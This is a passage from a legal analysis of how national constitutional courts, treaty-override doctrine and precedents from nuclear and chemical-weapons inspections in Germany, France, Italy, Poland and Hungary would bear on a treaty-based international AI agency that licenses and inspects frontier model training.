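The Court of Justice ruled only against Poland but worded its reasoning to cover every national court. It requires national courts to consult it before finding an EU act ultra vires and to accept its answer. German practice meets the first requirement, and the Federal Constitutional Court failed the second in 2020, when it refused to accept the answer. The German judges derive their power of review from the Basic Law, so a Court of Justice judgment does not remove it, and they are unlikely to give it up. But the Commission could now cite a direct precedent if it brought proceedings over another such ruling. The safest course for a national court that finds an answer unacceptable is to ask again, as the Italian Constitutional Court did in the *Taricco* dispute.

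A state can still ask the Court of Justice to consider its national identity under Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, as Austria did over noble titles, provided that it does not use the argument against the Union's shared values.

The judgment does not affect treaties outside EU law. Precedence over national constitutions is a doctrine of the EU's own legal order, and the Court has no authority to extend it to the Human Rights Convention, NATO or a worldwide AI agency. National courts could therefore apply identity and ultra vires review to such an agency as before. This would partly change if the EU itself joined the agency's treaty, because agreements the EU concludes become part of EU law. The Court of Justice would then probably claim final authority over the provisions within the EU's powers.

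### A tribunal that the government ignores

Reactions in Warsaw followed party lines. Justice Minister Waldemar Żurek said the judgment obliged the state to rebuild a genuine tribunal, while Beata Szydło, a former PiS prime minister, called it "usurpation and lawlessness", according to Notes from Poland (2025).

The new majority had tried to act earlier. In March 2024 the Sejm declared in a resolution that the Tribunal no longer fulfilled its constitutional functions. Parliament then passed a reform, but Duda sent it to the Tribunal, which found it unconstitutional. In Verfassungsblog's *The CJEU Versus the Constitutional Tribunal in Poland* (2025), the legal scholar Wojciech Sadurski notes that the Tribunal was again judging its own case. He expects the government to wait until enough judges' terms expire for it to appoint a majority, rather than remove sitting judges by resolution.

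At the start of 2026 the Tribunal was still largely in its old form, as Wahl reports, and the authorities were ignoring its decisions. President Karol Nawrocki, who is close to PiS, can veto any reform, and the government lacks the votes to override him. Parliament had also cut the Tribunal's budget, and its judges had gone unpaid for months, according to Polskie Radio. The government had asked the Court of Justice to rule against Poland in the case that led to the 2025 judgment, but the Commission can still ask the Court to fine Poland if it does not comply.

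The government's reluctance to obey an unlawfully composed court is understandable, but it leaves Poland without working constitutional review. A Polish company or voter with a sound objection to a new treaty would have no court whose ruling the government could be expected to follow.

### Hungary: identity, migration and patents

Hungary's governing party, Fidesz, gained influence over the Constitutional Court by legal means. After winning two-thirds of the seats in 2010, it changed how parliament nominates constitutional judges and enlarged the court from 11 to 15 members. By 2016 its majority had chosen most of the judges. Unlike its Polish counterpart, the Hungarian court has not been ruled an unlawful tribunal by any European court.

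In 2015 the EU decided to relocate asylum seekers from Italy and Greece to other member states, including 1,294 to Hungary. Hungary's ombudsman asked the Constitutional Court how far the Fundamental Law allowed such decisions. While the case was pending, the government held a referendum against relocation, which failed because turnout was too low. It also proposed a constitutional amendment to protect Hungary's identity, which fell two votes short in November 2016.

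Weeks later the court did much of what the amendment would have done. In decision 22/2016 it claimed the power to examine, as a last resort, whether the joint exercise of powers through the EU violates human dignity, another fundamental right, Hungary's sovereignty or its constitutional identity. The judges derived that identity from Hungary's "historical constitution", a body of older laws and traditions with no agreed list of contents. They gave examples such as parliamentary government, religious freedom and the protection of national minorities, but said the list was not exhaustive. This makes the Hungarian concept harder to predict than the German one, which rests on a written article of the constitution. The judges did not rule on the relocation decision itself. Parliament wrote the protection of constitutional identity into the Fundamental Law in 2018.

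Decision 32/2021 followed a December 2020 judgment in which the Court of Justice held that Hungary broke EU law by moving migrants without a right to stay back across its border fence without a proper procedure. The justice minister asked the Constitutional Court whether Hungary could carry out a judgment that might leave such people in the country indefinitely. The court declined to review that judgment or the precedence of EU law. It held that where the EU exercises a shared power ineffectively, Hungary may exercise it until the EU does so effectively. It left other authorities to decide whether the EU's exercise of its power was ineffective in this case.

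The Hungarian court's wording was much milder than the Polish tribunal's, but it gave the government a constitutional argument for continuing its existing practice. In June 2024 the Court of Justice ordered Hungary to pay €200 million, plus €1 million for each further day of delay, because it had still not complied with an earlier judgment.

Hungary's government signed the Unified Patent Court agreement and asked the Constitutional Court whether Hungary could ratify it. Article E of the Fundamental Law lets Hungary exercise powers jointly with other states through the EU's institutions, but the patent court is not one of those institutions. In Decision 9/2018, the Constitutional Court held that Hungary could not rely on Article E to move a whole class of private disputes to such a court and remove its decisions from Hungarian constitutional review. Hungary therefore could not ratify the agreement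 without amending the Fundamental Law.

German judges resolved a similar problem by treating the patent court as closely tied to the EU and requiring a two-thirds vote. The Hungarian reading is stricter, and it matters more for bodies outside the EU. If the example agency's own tribunal made the final decision on licence refusals, a Hungarian court following decision 9/2018 could hold that Hungary must amend its constitution to join. This is an inference, because the decision concerned private disputes and licence disputes fall under public law.

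The April 2026 parliamentary election did not by itself change these rulings. A constitutional interpretation stands until the court departs from it or two-thirds of all members of parliament vote to amend the text. Parliament needs the same majority to elect constitutional judges, who serve twelve years.

### Did German judges supply the tool?

In *The Uses and Abuses of Constitutional Pluralism* (2019), the political scientist R. Daniel Kelemen and the lawyer Laurent Pech criticise constitutional pluralism, the theory that neither national courts nor the Court of Justice should have the final say and that both should settle conflicts through mutual restraint. They argue that the theory invites abuse, because a court under a government's control can claim the same right to reject the Court of Justice's rulings as an independent one.

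Hungary's Constitutional Court cited German rulings on constitutional identity in 2016, and Poland's Constitutional Tribunal pointed to the German court in 2021. Within days of the German court's 2020 ruling on bond purchases, Polish Prime Minister Mateusz Morawiecki praised it as one of the most important in the EU's history. By then, German judges could foresee how others would use their reasoning, though they could not control it.

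Yet PiS took over the Tribunal before the party needed any doctrine about EU powers, and the Tribunal already had its own precedents from 2005 and 2010. Its rulings against the European Court of Human Rights also went well beyond anything in the German cases. The German example more plausibly made defiance look respectable than made it possible. Abolishing national review would remove that appearance of respectability, but it would also prevent courts from raising genuine objections, as Italian judges did in *Taricco* to protect defendants from an unforeseeable rule.

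### Telling review from pretext

If national review is to survive, other states and courts must be able to recognise when it is abused. It helps to ask who brought the case, whether the judges were independent of that applicant, whether they raised the problem with the international court before refusing to follow it, and who benefited from the ruling.

| Ruling | Applicant | Independent bench | International court consulted first | Who benefited |
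|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, bond purchases (2020) | Private complainants | Yes | Yes | Complainants, against their own government |
| Italy, *Taricco* (2018) | Two criminal courts | Yes | Yes | Defendants |
| Poland, K 18/04 (2005) | Deputies opposed to membership | Yes | No conflict found | Supporters of the treaty |
| Poland, K 3/21 (2021) | Prime Minister | No | No | The applicant |
| Poland, K 6/21 (2021) | Justice minister, as Prosecutor-General | No | Strasbourg had already ruled | The Tribunal's own members |
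| Hungary, 22/2016 | Ombudsman | Doubtful | No | The government |
| Hungary, 32/2021 | Justice minister | Doubtful | Luxembourg had already ruled | The applicant |
| Hungary, 9/2018 | Government | Doubtful | No conflict with an international ruling | No obvious winner |

The Polish rulings of 2021 fail every test that applies to them. The Hungarian decisions show why no single test is enough. A ruling requested by a respectable applicant, such as an ombudsman, and worded with restraint can still serve a government that wants to delay. Judges whose independence is in doubt can also decide a technical question properly. The same court issued decision 9/2018 at the government's request, but its reasoning follows the constitutional text and gave the government no advantage in any dispute.

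A government could imitate some of these signs, for example by finding a private complainant or having its judges refer a token question to the Court of Justice. How the judges were appointed is harder to disguise, so it should carry the most weight. Inside the EU, the Court of Justice has made this assessment largely unnecessary by forbidding every unilateral refusal to apply EU law. The members of a worldwide agency would have no such court. If a constitutional tribunal declared one of the agency's decisions void at its own government's request, the other members would have to judge for themselves whether they faced a real constitutional obstacle or a government that had decided not to comply.

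## Treaty override: whether a later statute can break the treaty

A government that no longer wants to comply with a treaty can have parliament pass a statute that contradicts it, even if no constitutional court has found fault with the treaty. Lawyers call this a treaty override when the treaty is still in force. The limits on transferring sovereign powers determine whether a state may join an international body, but not whether its courts will keep enforcing the treaty after parliament passes a conflicting statute. A country can be strict about joining and lenient about overrides, or the reverse. Germany sets elaborate conditions for joining, yet its parliament can override most treaties by ordinary statute. France may have to amend its constitution before it joins, but its courts then enforce the treaty even against later statutes.

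### A tax exemption with a new condition

In 1985 Germany and Turkey signed a treaty to avoid taxing the same income twice. Germany exempted the wages that its residents earned in Turkey, and could count them only when setting the tax rate on the residents' other income. The exemption did not depend on whether Turkey collected tax. The Bundestag approved the treaty in 1989.

In 2003 the German parliament amended the Income Tax Act so that foreign wages exempt under a tax treaty would be exempted, "irrespective of such treaty", only if the taxpayer proved that they had paid the foreign tax or that the other state had waived it. Legislators had in mind pilots, sailors and hauliers, who work in several countries and can easily leave their wages undeclared. A married couple did not provide this proof for the husband's 2004 wages from Turkey, so the tax office taxed everything he had earned.

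The Federal Finance Court, Germany's highest tax court, had long accepted such statutes. In January 2012 it changed its position and asked the constitutional court whether the new condition was void. It relied on two of the constitutional court's rulings from 2004. In one, the constitutional court had held that German authorities must respect international law where possible. In the other, it had said that parliament may exceptionally disregard a treaty if that is the only way to prevent a violation of fundamental constitutional principles. The tax court concluded that any other override needs a special justification and is unconstitutional if parliament could have chosen a milder measure.

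### Why the later statute prevails

The Federal Constitutional Court's *Order of the Second Senate of 15 December 2015* (2 BvL 1/12) upheld the tax statute. The court decided the dispute over the Florence arrest warrant on the same day.

In Germany, a treaty has only the rank of the ordinary statute that approves it. The general rules of international law, such as customary law, rank above statutes under Article 25 of the Basic Law. One of these rules is that states must keep their agreements, but the Federal Constitutional Court held that it does not raise every treaty clause to the same rank. When two statutes of equal rank conflict, the later one normally prevails, unless the earlier one is more specific.

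The tax court's supporters argued that an approval act is a special kind of statute, which parliament may repeal only by means that international law allows. The judges rejected this mainly on democratic grounds. In a democracy power is temporary, so a newly elected parliament must be able to revise what its predecessors decided. The Bundestag cannot terminate a treaty itself, because the Basic Law leaves that to the executive. If it also could not legislate against a treaty, its approval would bind all later parliaments until a government chose to terminate the treaty.

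The constitution's openness to international law did not change the result. The judges accepted that this unwritten principle has constitutional rank but treated it mainly as a guide to interpretation. German courts must presume that parliament did not intend to break a treaty and must read a statute accordingly where its wording permits. They cannot do so if parliament has clearly stated the opposite, as it did in 2003.

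The Bundesverfassungsgericht's English press release, *Treaty overrides by national statutory law are permissible under the Constitution* (2016), has a broader title than the German version, which mentions only double-taxation treaties. The ruling's scope lies between the two. It covers ordinary treaties in general, but not those that fall under a more specific article of the Basic Law, and the judges noted that the constitution gives inviolable human rights special protection.

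### König's dissent

Justice Doris König thought the majority had given parliament "carte blanche" to break treaties deliberately. In her view, the rule that a later statute prevails hides a conflict between democracy and the rule of law, which includes keeping legal commitments. She argued that neither principle should automatically prevail. Before overriding a treaty, parliament should have to weigh the statute's purpose and urgency, its effect on people who benefit from the treaty, the consequences of a breach, and above all whether Germany could lawfully end or change the treaty within a reasonable time. The constitutional court would review the result but leave parliament some latitude.

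Applying this test, she would have struck down the tax condition. Its purpose was legitimate, and the couple had no strong claim to escape tax in both countries. But the matter was not urgent, and Germany could have given notice in 2003 or in the first half of 2004. It did so in 2009, and the new treaty of 2011 lets Germany tax income that would otherwise go untaxed.

The majority replied that terminating a treaty is not necessarily milder than overriding it. Termination usually ends the whole treaty, including the parts both sides want to keep, and exposes taxpayers to double taxation in the meantime.

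Giegerich (2016), in the commentary *Völkerrechtsfreundlichkeit "light"* (roughly, "friendliness to international law, light"), sided with König in harsher terms. He questioned whether the court needed to rule on treaty override at all, since it had left open whether the tax condition broke the treaty. The German government had argued that the condition merely spelled out an unwritten exception for abuse. Giegerich suggested asking for Turkey's reading of the treaty, because the German and Turkish governments together control what it means.

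He also disputed the argument that overriding a treaty is parliament's only way to get out of it. Most bills come from the government, as this one did, and the government can also terminate treaties. If members of parliament propose the bill themselves, their majority can normally persuade the government to renegotiate. As a last resort, he argued, parliament could pass a statute requiring the government to act.

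Paulus (2023), in *Völkerrechtsfreundlichkeit in der Rechtsprechung des Bundesverfassungsgerichts*, is more sympathetic to the majority. Paulus, a former judge of the constitutional court who did not sit in the case, thinks König's balancing test would create considerable legal uncertainty without securing precedence for international law. He expects deliberate overrides to remain rare outside tax treaties. He adds that more recent rulings depend mainly on whether a court can reconcile the statute with the treaty, so parliament may not need to state explicitly that it intends to override the treaty.

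Giegerich is persuasive about the Turkish case, in which the government proposed the breach and had a lawful alternative. The majority's argument is better suited to a treaty with no exit, or with a notice period longer than a parliamentary term, although König's test would also allow an override in those cases. Her test would require judges to assess how urgent a policy is and whether negotiations might succeed, but German courts make comparable assessments whenever they review whether a statute is proportionate.

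The court's reliance on democracy also raised a question about the eternity clause. Many constitutions give treaties precedence over statutes. Giegerich asks whether Germany could still adopt such a rule by constitutional amendment if parliament's freedom to override treaties is part of the core of democracy that the clause protects. It would be surprising if it could not, since other democracies have this rule and the Basic Law already places the general rules of international law above statutes.

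### What an override does not change

As the Federal Constitutional Court has said, an override changes the law that German courts apply but not what Germany owes its treaty partners. The other state can demand that Germany comply, or seek compensation if compliance is impossible. If the breach concerns a provision essential to the treaty's purpose, the other state may terminate or suspend the treaty, even if it has no exit clause. Turkey took none of these steps over the tax condition.

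Giegerich still thought the majority had played down the breach. International law forbids an override and requires the state to repeal the statute, rather than merely attaching consequences to it. But international law cannot make the statute void in domestic law, so it depends on national courts and parliaments to remedy the breach.

### Whether Article 24 gives stronger protection

The German judges excepted certain more specific provisions, including Article 24, from the later-law rule. They added that when parliament transfers powers to an international body under Article 23 or 24, it may also give that body's law precedence over German law. The tax treaty had transferred no powers, so they did not say whether a later parliament could withdraw that precedence by statute.

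Paulus argues that transfers under Article 24 prevail over statutes and yield, if at all, only to other constitutional law. On this view, an ordinary statute could not cancel a decision that an international body had validly taken under transferred powers. The patent court order of 2020 gives him some support, although it concerned Article 23. It rests on the premise that parliament cannot take back a transferred power on its own, which would make little sense if a later statute could do so.

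The argument from democracy, by contrast, favours letting a later statute override the treaty. Parliament can transfer powers under Article 24 by a simple majority, and if power is temporary, it is not obvious why a later simple majority should not be able to undo the transfer. Precedence also depends on the statute that granted it, which a later parliament could amend.

One way to reconcile these positions is to distinguish leaving a body from disobeying it. In the Maastricht judgment, the court said that Germany could ultimately end its EU membership by a contrary act. Parliament might likewise be able to revoke a whole transfer under Article 24, but not to remain a member while exempting whomever it chose from the body's decisions. Revocation would breach the treaty if the treaty did not yet allow withdrawal. This distinction would respect the will of a new majority and still give the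 transfer some meaning, but it is an inference, and the court has not ruled on it.

Even on Paulus's view, the protection might not cover the whole treaty. If the example agency refused a company a licence, its decision would rest on a transferred power. But the duty to pay contributions binds only the state and looks like an ordinary treaty obligation, which a later German statute could override.

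### The rank of treaties in four countries

The constitutions of France, Poland, the Czech Republic and the Netherlands put treaties above statutes. Italy reached a similar result through its courts. Article 117 of its constitution, as amended in 2001, requires legislation to respect the state's international obligations. In Judgments 348 and 349 of 2007, on compensation for land that public authorities had taken, the Constitutional Court applied this requirement to statutes that conflicted with the European Convention on Human Rights. It ranked the Convention between the constitution and ordinary statutes. Italian judges may not set a conflicting statute aside themselves but must refer it to the Constitutional Court, which first checks that the treaty rule is compatible with the constitution. This check covers the whole constitution, so it is stricter than the counter-limits that apply to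 EU law.

| Country | Provision | Treaty against a later statute | Who resolves the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Article 59(2) | The later statute prevails if it clearly departs from the treaty | Any court |
| France | Article 55 | The treaty prevails, provided the other parties apply it | Any court, by setting the statute aside |
| Italy | Article 117(1) | The treaty prevails if it is compatible with the constitution | The Constitutional Court, by annulling the statute |
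| Poland | Article 91(2) | The treaty prevails if parliament consented to ratification by statute | Any court, or the Constitutional Tribunal by annulling the statute |

French courts took some time to use this power. In 1975 the Constitutional Council refused to test statutes against treaties, because its task was to compare them with the constitution. That same year the Court of Cassation, the highest court for civil and criminal cases, began setting aside later statutes that conflicted with treaties. The Conseil d'État followed only in 1989.

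### An exemption for a national champion

Suppose the treaty creating the example agency itself requires every developer that trains a model above 10^26 operations to protect the model against theft in a precisely defined way. One domestic company finds this too expensive. To protect the company from foreign competitors, parliament exempts it by name, "irrespective of the treaty". A domestic rival that has already paid for the safeguards goes to court. No court has decided such a case, so the outcomes are inferences from the rules above.

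In Germany the rival could not rely on the treaty, because the later statute is clear, but it could argue that the exemption violates equal treatment. The same argument came up in the married couple's case, where the judges accepted the tax condition because employees can hide foreign wages more easily than businesses can hide profits. A wish to help one company is a much weaker reason for unequal treatment. But parliament could avoid this objection by exempting every German developer, which would make the breach of the treaty worse.

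The French rival could ask an administrative court to order the authorities to enforce the treaty. If the clause was precise enough to apply directly, the judges would disregard the exemption, however clearly parliament had worded it. The company's best defence would be that other members were not applying the treaty either. France would have to renegotiate or leave the treaty to free the company from the duty. A right to withdraw would make this easier, and such a right already helps a treaty pass French constitutional review.

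An Italian judge would suspend the case and ask the Constitutional Court, which would probably annul the exemption for everyone.

The Polish rival would have a strong case in principle, since any court may apply the treaty instead of the statute. But a government that wanted to save the exemption could ask the Constitutional Tribunal to declare the treaty clause unconstitutional, as ministers did with other treaties in 2021. While the authorities ignore the Tribunal's rulings, as they did at the start of 2026, neither company could be sure which law applied.

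The result could differ if the agency had refused the company a training licence and parliament then passed a statute allowing the training run. In Germany, the refusal would prevail over the statute if Paulus is right about Article 24. Article 91(3) of the Polish constitution gives an organisation's own rules precedence over statutes if its founding treaty says so, though an individual licence decision may not count as a rule. The Italian Constitutional Court reasoned in 2007 that the Human Rights Convention, unlike EU law, did not limit sovereignty under Article 11. A licensing agency arguably would, so Italian judges might be able to set the statute aside themselves. A direct power over companies is harder to transfer than an ordinary treaty duty, but a later parliament may also have more difficulty undoing it.

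In all four countries, the state would be in breach once it let the company skip the safeguards or start the forbidden run. Under Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a member can suspend its own duties if another member's material breach radically changes the position of every party. The drafters had disarmament treaties in mind, where a state that keeps its promise is left exposed if another rearms. Members of an AI agency could make the same argument if one of them exempted its leading developer, and each suspension would give the remaining members another reason to exempt their own companies.

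## International inspectors on national territory

Members of an AI agency would learn of many breaches by other members through inspections. The example agency may inspect data centres and developers at 48 hours' notice. No court has ruled on such a power, but inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) have worked in German nuclear plants since 1977, and a similar regime for chemical weapons has covered German industry since 1997. The German government treated neither arrangement as a transfer of sovereign powers to the inspectors.

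### Nuclear safeguards

States without nuclear weapons that join the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 must let the IAEA check that they do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Germany already had international inspectors from the European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom). In 1973 Euratom, its seven members without nuclear weapons and the IAEA signed a verification agreement under which Euratom kept its own inspections and the IAEA would mainly observe a share of them. The IAEA could carry out its own inspections only in defined cases, and routine visits covered only agreed "strategic points" in a plant.

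The German approval bill, the Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zu dem Übereinkommen vom 5. April 1973* (1973), bases parliament's consent on Article 59(2), the rule for ordinary treaties, and its stated reasons do not mention Article 24(1). The agreement's preamble, by contrast, describes Euratom as part of the European Communities, whose institutions hold powers that can take effect directly in national law.

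IAEA inspectors began work in March 1977, before Germany had a general statute on plant operators' duties toward them. The government had hoped for a European regulation, but one member state blocked it. The Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Ausführungsgesetzes zu dem Übereinkommen vom 5. April 1973* (1979) set out those duties. It required operators to admit inspectors who could prove their authority, show them records, and let them measure material and attach seals and instruments.

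Euratom and the IAEA agree an annex for each plant, with the German government's consent, and had completed about 80 by 1979. According to the explanatory memorandum, an operator may refuse an inspector's demand that goes beyond the annex. Only a German authority can compel the operator, and only if it thinks the annex covers the demand. The operator can then challenge that decision in the administrative courts. Germany also pays for any damage the inspectors cause, as if they were its own officials.

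In 1998 Germany signed an Additional Protocol that extended inspectors' access beyond declared nuclear material when it took effect in 2004. Inspectors can visit places such as research sites, usually at 24 hours' notice, and take environmental samples. Germany passed a separate implementing statute in 2000. A state can keep control over this wider access, as Austria does. Under the Austrian law, as reproduced by the legal database JUSLINE, the national authority designates additional places for environmental sampling and can open other places to the IAEA in agreement with the foreign minister.

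### Chemical weapons inspections

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 extends inspections further into ordinary industry. Its inspectors make routine visits to companies that produce or use certain chemicals, with a limit of two a year per plant except for the most dangerous substances. A member that suspects another of cheating can also demand a challenge inspection anywhere in that country. According to Wasil's *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (2024), the inspectors can arrive within 12 hours of notice. No member had used a challenge inspection by 2024.

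The convention provides for possible conflicts between such an inspection and a national constitution. The accused state must allow the greatest possible access, but it may take account of its constitutional duties on property rights and on searches and seizures. If it gives less than full access, it must make every reasonable effort to dispel the suspicion in another way, and it may not use the exception to hide a violation. A state can therefore wait for a judge's warrant and still comply with the convention.

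Under the German government's bill implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention, *Entwurf eines Ausführungsgesetzes zu dem Übereinkommen vom 13. Januar 1993* (1994), inspections normally take place only in the presence of a German escort team. The Federal Export Office provides the escorts for civilian sites and the Bundeswehr for military ones. The inspectors tell the escort leader what they need, and the leader turns their requests into orders to the company.

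The memorandum states that the convention transfers no sovereign rights to the inspectors and that they cannot give orders to a company. The bill says the inspectors are "authorised" to enter premises and read files, but the government explained that this creates no supranational authority. The inspectors may use these powers only as far as the escort leader's orders allow, and the company can challenge those orders in a German court. It must obey in the meantime, because a challenge does not automatically suspend the order. A company that refuses risks a fine, and the person responsible risks up to five years in prison if the refusal could seriously endanger Germany's foreign relations.

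Parliament passed the act in August 1994. The Bundesgesetzblatt's *Gesetz zur Änderung des Ausführungsgesetzes zum Chemiewaffenübereinkommen sowie außenwirtschaftlicher Vorschriften* (2024) amended it thirty years later, so the model has lasted. The Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Ausführungsgesetzes zu dem Vertrag vom 24. September 1996* (1998) also proposed national powers for inspections under the nuclear test ban treaty.

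These memoranda record the government's legal opinion, which no constitutional court has confirmed. One could object that the escort leader has little real choice, because Germany has promised the other members that it will admit the inspectors. Also, under the 1984 missile ruling, a state can transfer powers even to a body that gives no orders to anyone in the country.

The government's view is still the better one. An ordinary treaty duty also leaves a state little choice, but that does not make it a transfer of sovereign powers. The German authority can reject a demand that exceeds the inspectors' mandate, and a German court can correct the authority. The inspectors also make no decisions about the company's business. As Wasil points out, the IAEA and the chemical weapons organisation mainly inspect and report, and leave most enforcement to their members and the UN Security Council. After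 inspectors found violations in Syria, Russia's support for the country blocked stricter measures. Weak enforcement is one reason why the inspections have fitted so easily within national constitutions.

### Article 13 and business premises

Article 13 of Germany's Basic Law declares the home inviolable. On 13 October 1971 the Federal Constitutional Court held that this protection also covers business premises, but less strictly. Officials may enter and look around a workplace without a judge's order if a statute authorises it and clearly states the purpose and extent of the visit. The visit must be necessary for that purpose and take place during the premises' normal business hours.

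The Bundesrat cited this ruling in 1979, when it asked for the words "during business hours" in the nuclear bill, and the Bundesregierung agreed. The chemical weapons bill contains the same limit for routine inspections. Inspectors may come at night or enter a home only during a challenge inspection or an investigation after an alleged attack, and they may enter a home only to avert an urgent danger.

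Officials search a place when they look for something the occupant has not disclosed. A search of a home or office needs a basis in statute and, under Article 13, a judge's order unless delay would be dangerous. The chemical weapons bill lets a regional court order a search if facts suggest that it will produce evidence of a serious breach. In an emergency, the German escort leader may make the decision instead.

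The same distinction between ordinary visits and searches would hold for a data centre, although no court has applied it to one. Counting chips in a hall that the operator opens to inspectors would be an ordinary visit, but going through the servers for an undeclared training run would be a search and need a judge's order. The agency's 48 hours' notice should normally leave time to get one. Whether inspectors come during business hours would matter little in a building where staff work around the clock.

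### What AI inspectors would need to see

The UN Scientific Advisory Board's 2025 brief *Verification of Frontier AI*, written by independent scientists, concludes that inspectors could use current or near-term methods to verify the amount and location of computing power, how a company divides it between training and use, where training data came from, and whether a developer carried out agreed safety tests. Inspectors could not reliably verify a model's inner workings, because current techniques for understanding models are too weak. Even unlimited access to a model would therefore leave some questions open, which weakens the case for demanding it.

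The lightest scheme in the brief requires no foreign inspector. Developers would notify their government or an international body before a large training run, and data-centre operators would check that they had done so before renting them the chips. A national statute could impose both duties. Developers could evade the scheme by renting computing power in a country that has not joined it.

An inspector could sometimes clear a site by counting its chips. A site with 3,000 chips, each completing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, would need more than two and a half years to reach the example agency's limit of 10^26 operations, so a short visit would be enough unless the developer was spreading the run over several sites. If the board lowered the limit to 10^25, the same chips could reach it in about 14 weeks, and the inspector would have to find out what they were computing. A lower limit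 would therefore make inspections more intrusive as well as more frequent.

Nuclear and chemical inspectors mostly look for particular materials at declared sites. Inspectors at a data centre have no such material to look for, because the same chips can train a new model or run an existing one for customers. They may need activity logs or the training code to tell which is happening, and they may need to run the model itself to check a safety test. The developer's most valuable asset is the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. A rival who copies the weights and the code to run them has the product, whereas a chemical sample seldom reveals that much about a business.

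Engineers are working on ways to check an AI model without handing it over. In confidential computing, the developer supplies the model and the evaluator supplies the test. A protected part of the chip runs code that both have reviewed, and each side learns only the result. The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that this probably cannot withstand every attack by a state. The board also suggests neutral data centres that the parties build and guard together.

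German courts would probably take these techniques into account. The Federal Constitutional Court held in 2006 that freedom of occupation protects trade secrets, so a German order to disclose them must be proportionate. If inspectors can answer their question using confidential computing, an order to hand over a copy of the weights would be hard to justify. This is an inference from the general rule, since no court has considered model weights.

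### Three versions of the agency's inspections

The treaty could leave powers of compulsion to national officials, give them to the agency, or replace most visits with monitoring equipment. The table gives the probable result for each version, inferred from the precedents.

| Question | Escorted inspectors | Inspectors with their own authority | Continuous remote monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer of sovereign powers? | Probably not | Yes | Only if the agency can issue orders or control the chips |
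| Who authorises a search? | A German judge | Whoever the treaty names | Unclear when monitoring becomes a search |
| Who protects trade secrets? | The German escort and courts | The agency and its tribunal | Whoever decides what data the equipment sends |
| Where can a company sue? | German courts | Mainly the agency's tribunal | German courts over installation, the tribunal over later use of the data |
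| French constitutional amendment? | Probably not | Probably | Uncertain |

#### Escorts with the power to compel

German law on escorted inspections is well developed, and the agency could largely copy it. The main gap is that the chemical weapons act requires a company to let the inspectors in and sue afterwards, although a German court can suspend an order in urgent proceedings. A court can compensate a factory for lost production months later, but it cannot recover leaked weights. A statute on AI inspections should therefore let a judge decide quickly on access to weights and code, before the inspectors see them.

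The existing rules on secrets also need tightening. The nuclear bill excluded inspections that impair the protection of trade secrets, but the German government argued that an inspector does not impair it merely by learning a secret. That argument is reasonable for the layout of a fuel plant, which the IAEA must keep confidential, but less reassuring for a file that someone can copy in minutes. The chemical weapons bill is a better model because it requires an operator that keeps inspectors out of part of a site to show by other means that nothing forbidden happens there.

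In its 1999 ruling on the International Criminal Court, France's Constitutional Council accepted searches that French authorities carry out under French procedure. Escorted AI inspections fit that description. France ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1995 without a constitutional amendment, although nobody had referred the Convention to the Council.

The practical drawback is that a government wanting to shield its leading developer controls the officials who are supposed to let inspectors in. It can send the escort late or interpret the inspectors' mandate narrowly. The treaty can make unjustified delay a breach, but the agency still cannot enter without the government's help.

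#### Inspectors who enter on their own authority

Germany has accepted this model once, in Euratom. Under Article 81 of the Euratom Treaty, inspectors have access at all times to all places, data and people concerned with nuclear material. If a company resists, the Commission asks the President of the Court of Justice for an order. In urgent cases, it can issue the order itself and seek approval afterwards. National authorities must then ensure that the inspectors get in. Germany joined Euratom under Article 24(1) of its Basic Law, so the constitution does not rule out such a power. However, a new AI agency would have to set up a supranational court like the one Euratom came with.

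That court is all the more necessary because Article 13 binds German authorities but would not directly bind inspectors acting under transferred powers. If the treaty transferred the power of compulsion from German officials to the inspectors, it could also remove the German judge who would have had to approve a search. The treaty would then need a comparable safeguard to meet the condition of equivalent protection.

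The European Court of Human Rights indicated the minimum safeguards for inspections in *Delta Pekárny* (2014). It found that Czech competition officials had violated a bakery company's rights because they inspected its premises without a warrant and no court effectively reviewed the inspection afterwards. So thorough review by a court can make up for a missing warrant. For inspections involving model weights, prior approval would be much safer, because later review cannot undo a leak.

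EU competition law offers a compromise in which the Commission's inspectors have their own right to enter a company's premises but rely on national police if the company resists. Where national law requires a judge to approve police assistance, the judge checks that the coercive measures are neither arbitrary nor excessive, but may not review whether the inspection is necessary. An international agency on this model would still hold transferred powers, but the state would keep its monopoly on force.

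France would probably have to amend its constitution to admit international AI inspectors. In its 1999 ruling, the Constitutional Council objected to letting a prosecutor interview willing witnesses without French officials present, and entering a company's premises without its consent is far more intrusive. The government could argue that the Council was protecting the role of French judicial authorities in criminal cases, whereas AI inspectors would only check compliance with a treaty. That argument is reasonable, but the government could not safely rely on it.

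#### Monitoring that never stops

Permanent monitoring equipment already has precedents. IAEA inspectors install seals and instruments in German nuclear plants, and the chemical weapons act allows instruments that continuously monitor certain licensed plants. The brief on AI verification proposes meters that would record a chip's energy use and its traffic with other chips, and detect tampering, without revealing what the chip is computing.

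If a German statute required operators to install such meters, and the agency only received the readings, the arrangement would resemble the existing ones and probably transfer no sovereign powers. The agency would need transferred powers to directly order a company to install a device or change what the device reports.

Article 13 is poorly suited to monitoring by installed devices. The court's 1971 rules are based on visits by officials, so a limit to business hours means nothing for a meter that runs day and night. Article 13 also requires a judge's order for technical surveillance of a home to avert danger, but that rule is aimed at devices such as hidden microphones, and no court has decided whether it covers an openly installed meter in a server hall. A simple energy meter would probably be lawful if the statute stated exactly what the meter records and why. Detailed activity logs are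 more doubtful because they could reveal the developer's methods and data about customers who have no part in training. Those customers' privacy rights would also have to be considered.

A company would also have trouble finding a decision to challenge. It could contest the order to install the equipment, but not each of the thousands of readings that follow. The statute or treaty would have to limit in advance what the agency may collect, how long it may keep the data and who may see it.

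The French ruling does not clearly settle the question, because it dealt with people who gather evidence on site. A cautious design would send every reading to the French authorities and the agency at the same time. The authorities would then know everything the agency knew, which is much of what they gain by attending an inspection.

According to a brief by the UN Scientific Advisory Board, estimates for verification built into chips range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossible. The brief also describes future hardware that could enforce a rule as well as report compliance. A chip that stopped whenever a training run exceeded a set limit would need no inspector, escort or order. If the agency controlled that limit, Germany would have transferred sovereign powers, however the treaty described the device.

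## International licences for AI training, and how to draft the agency

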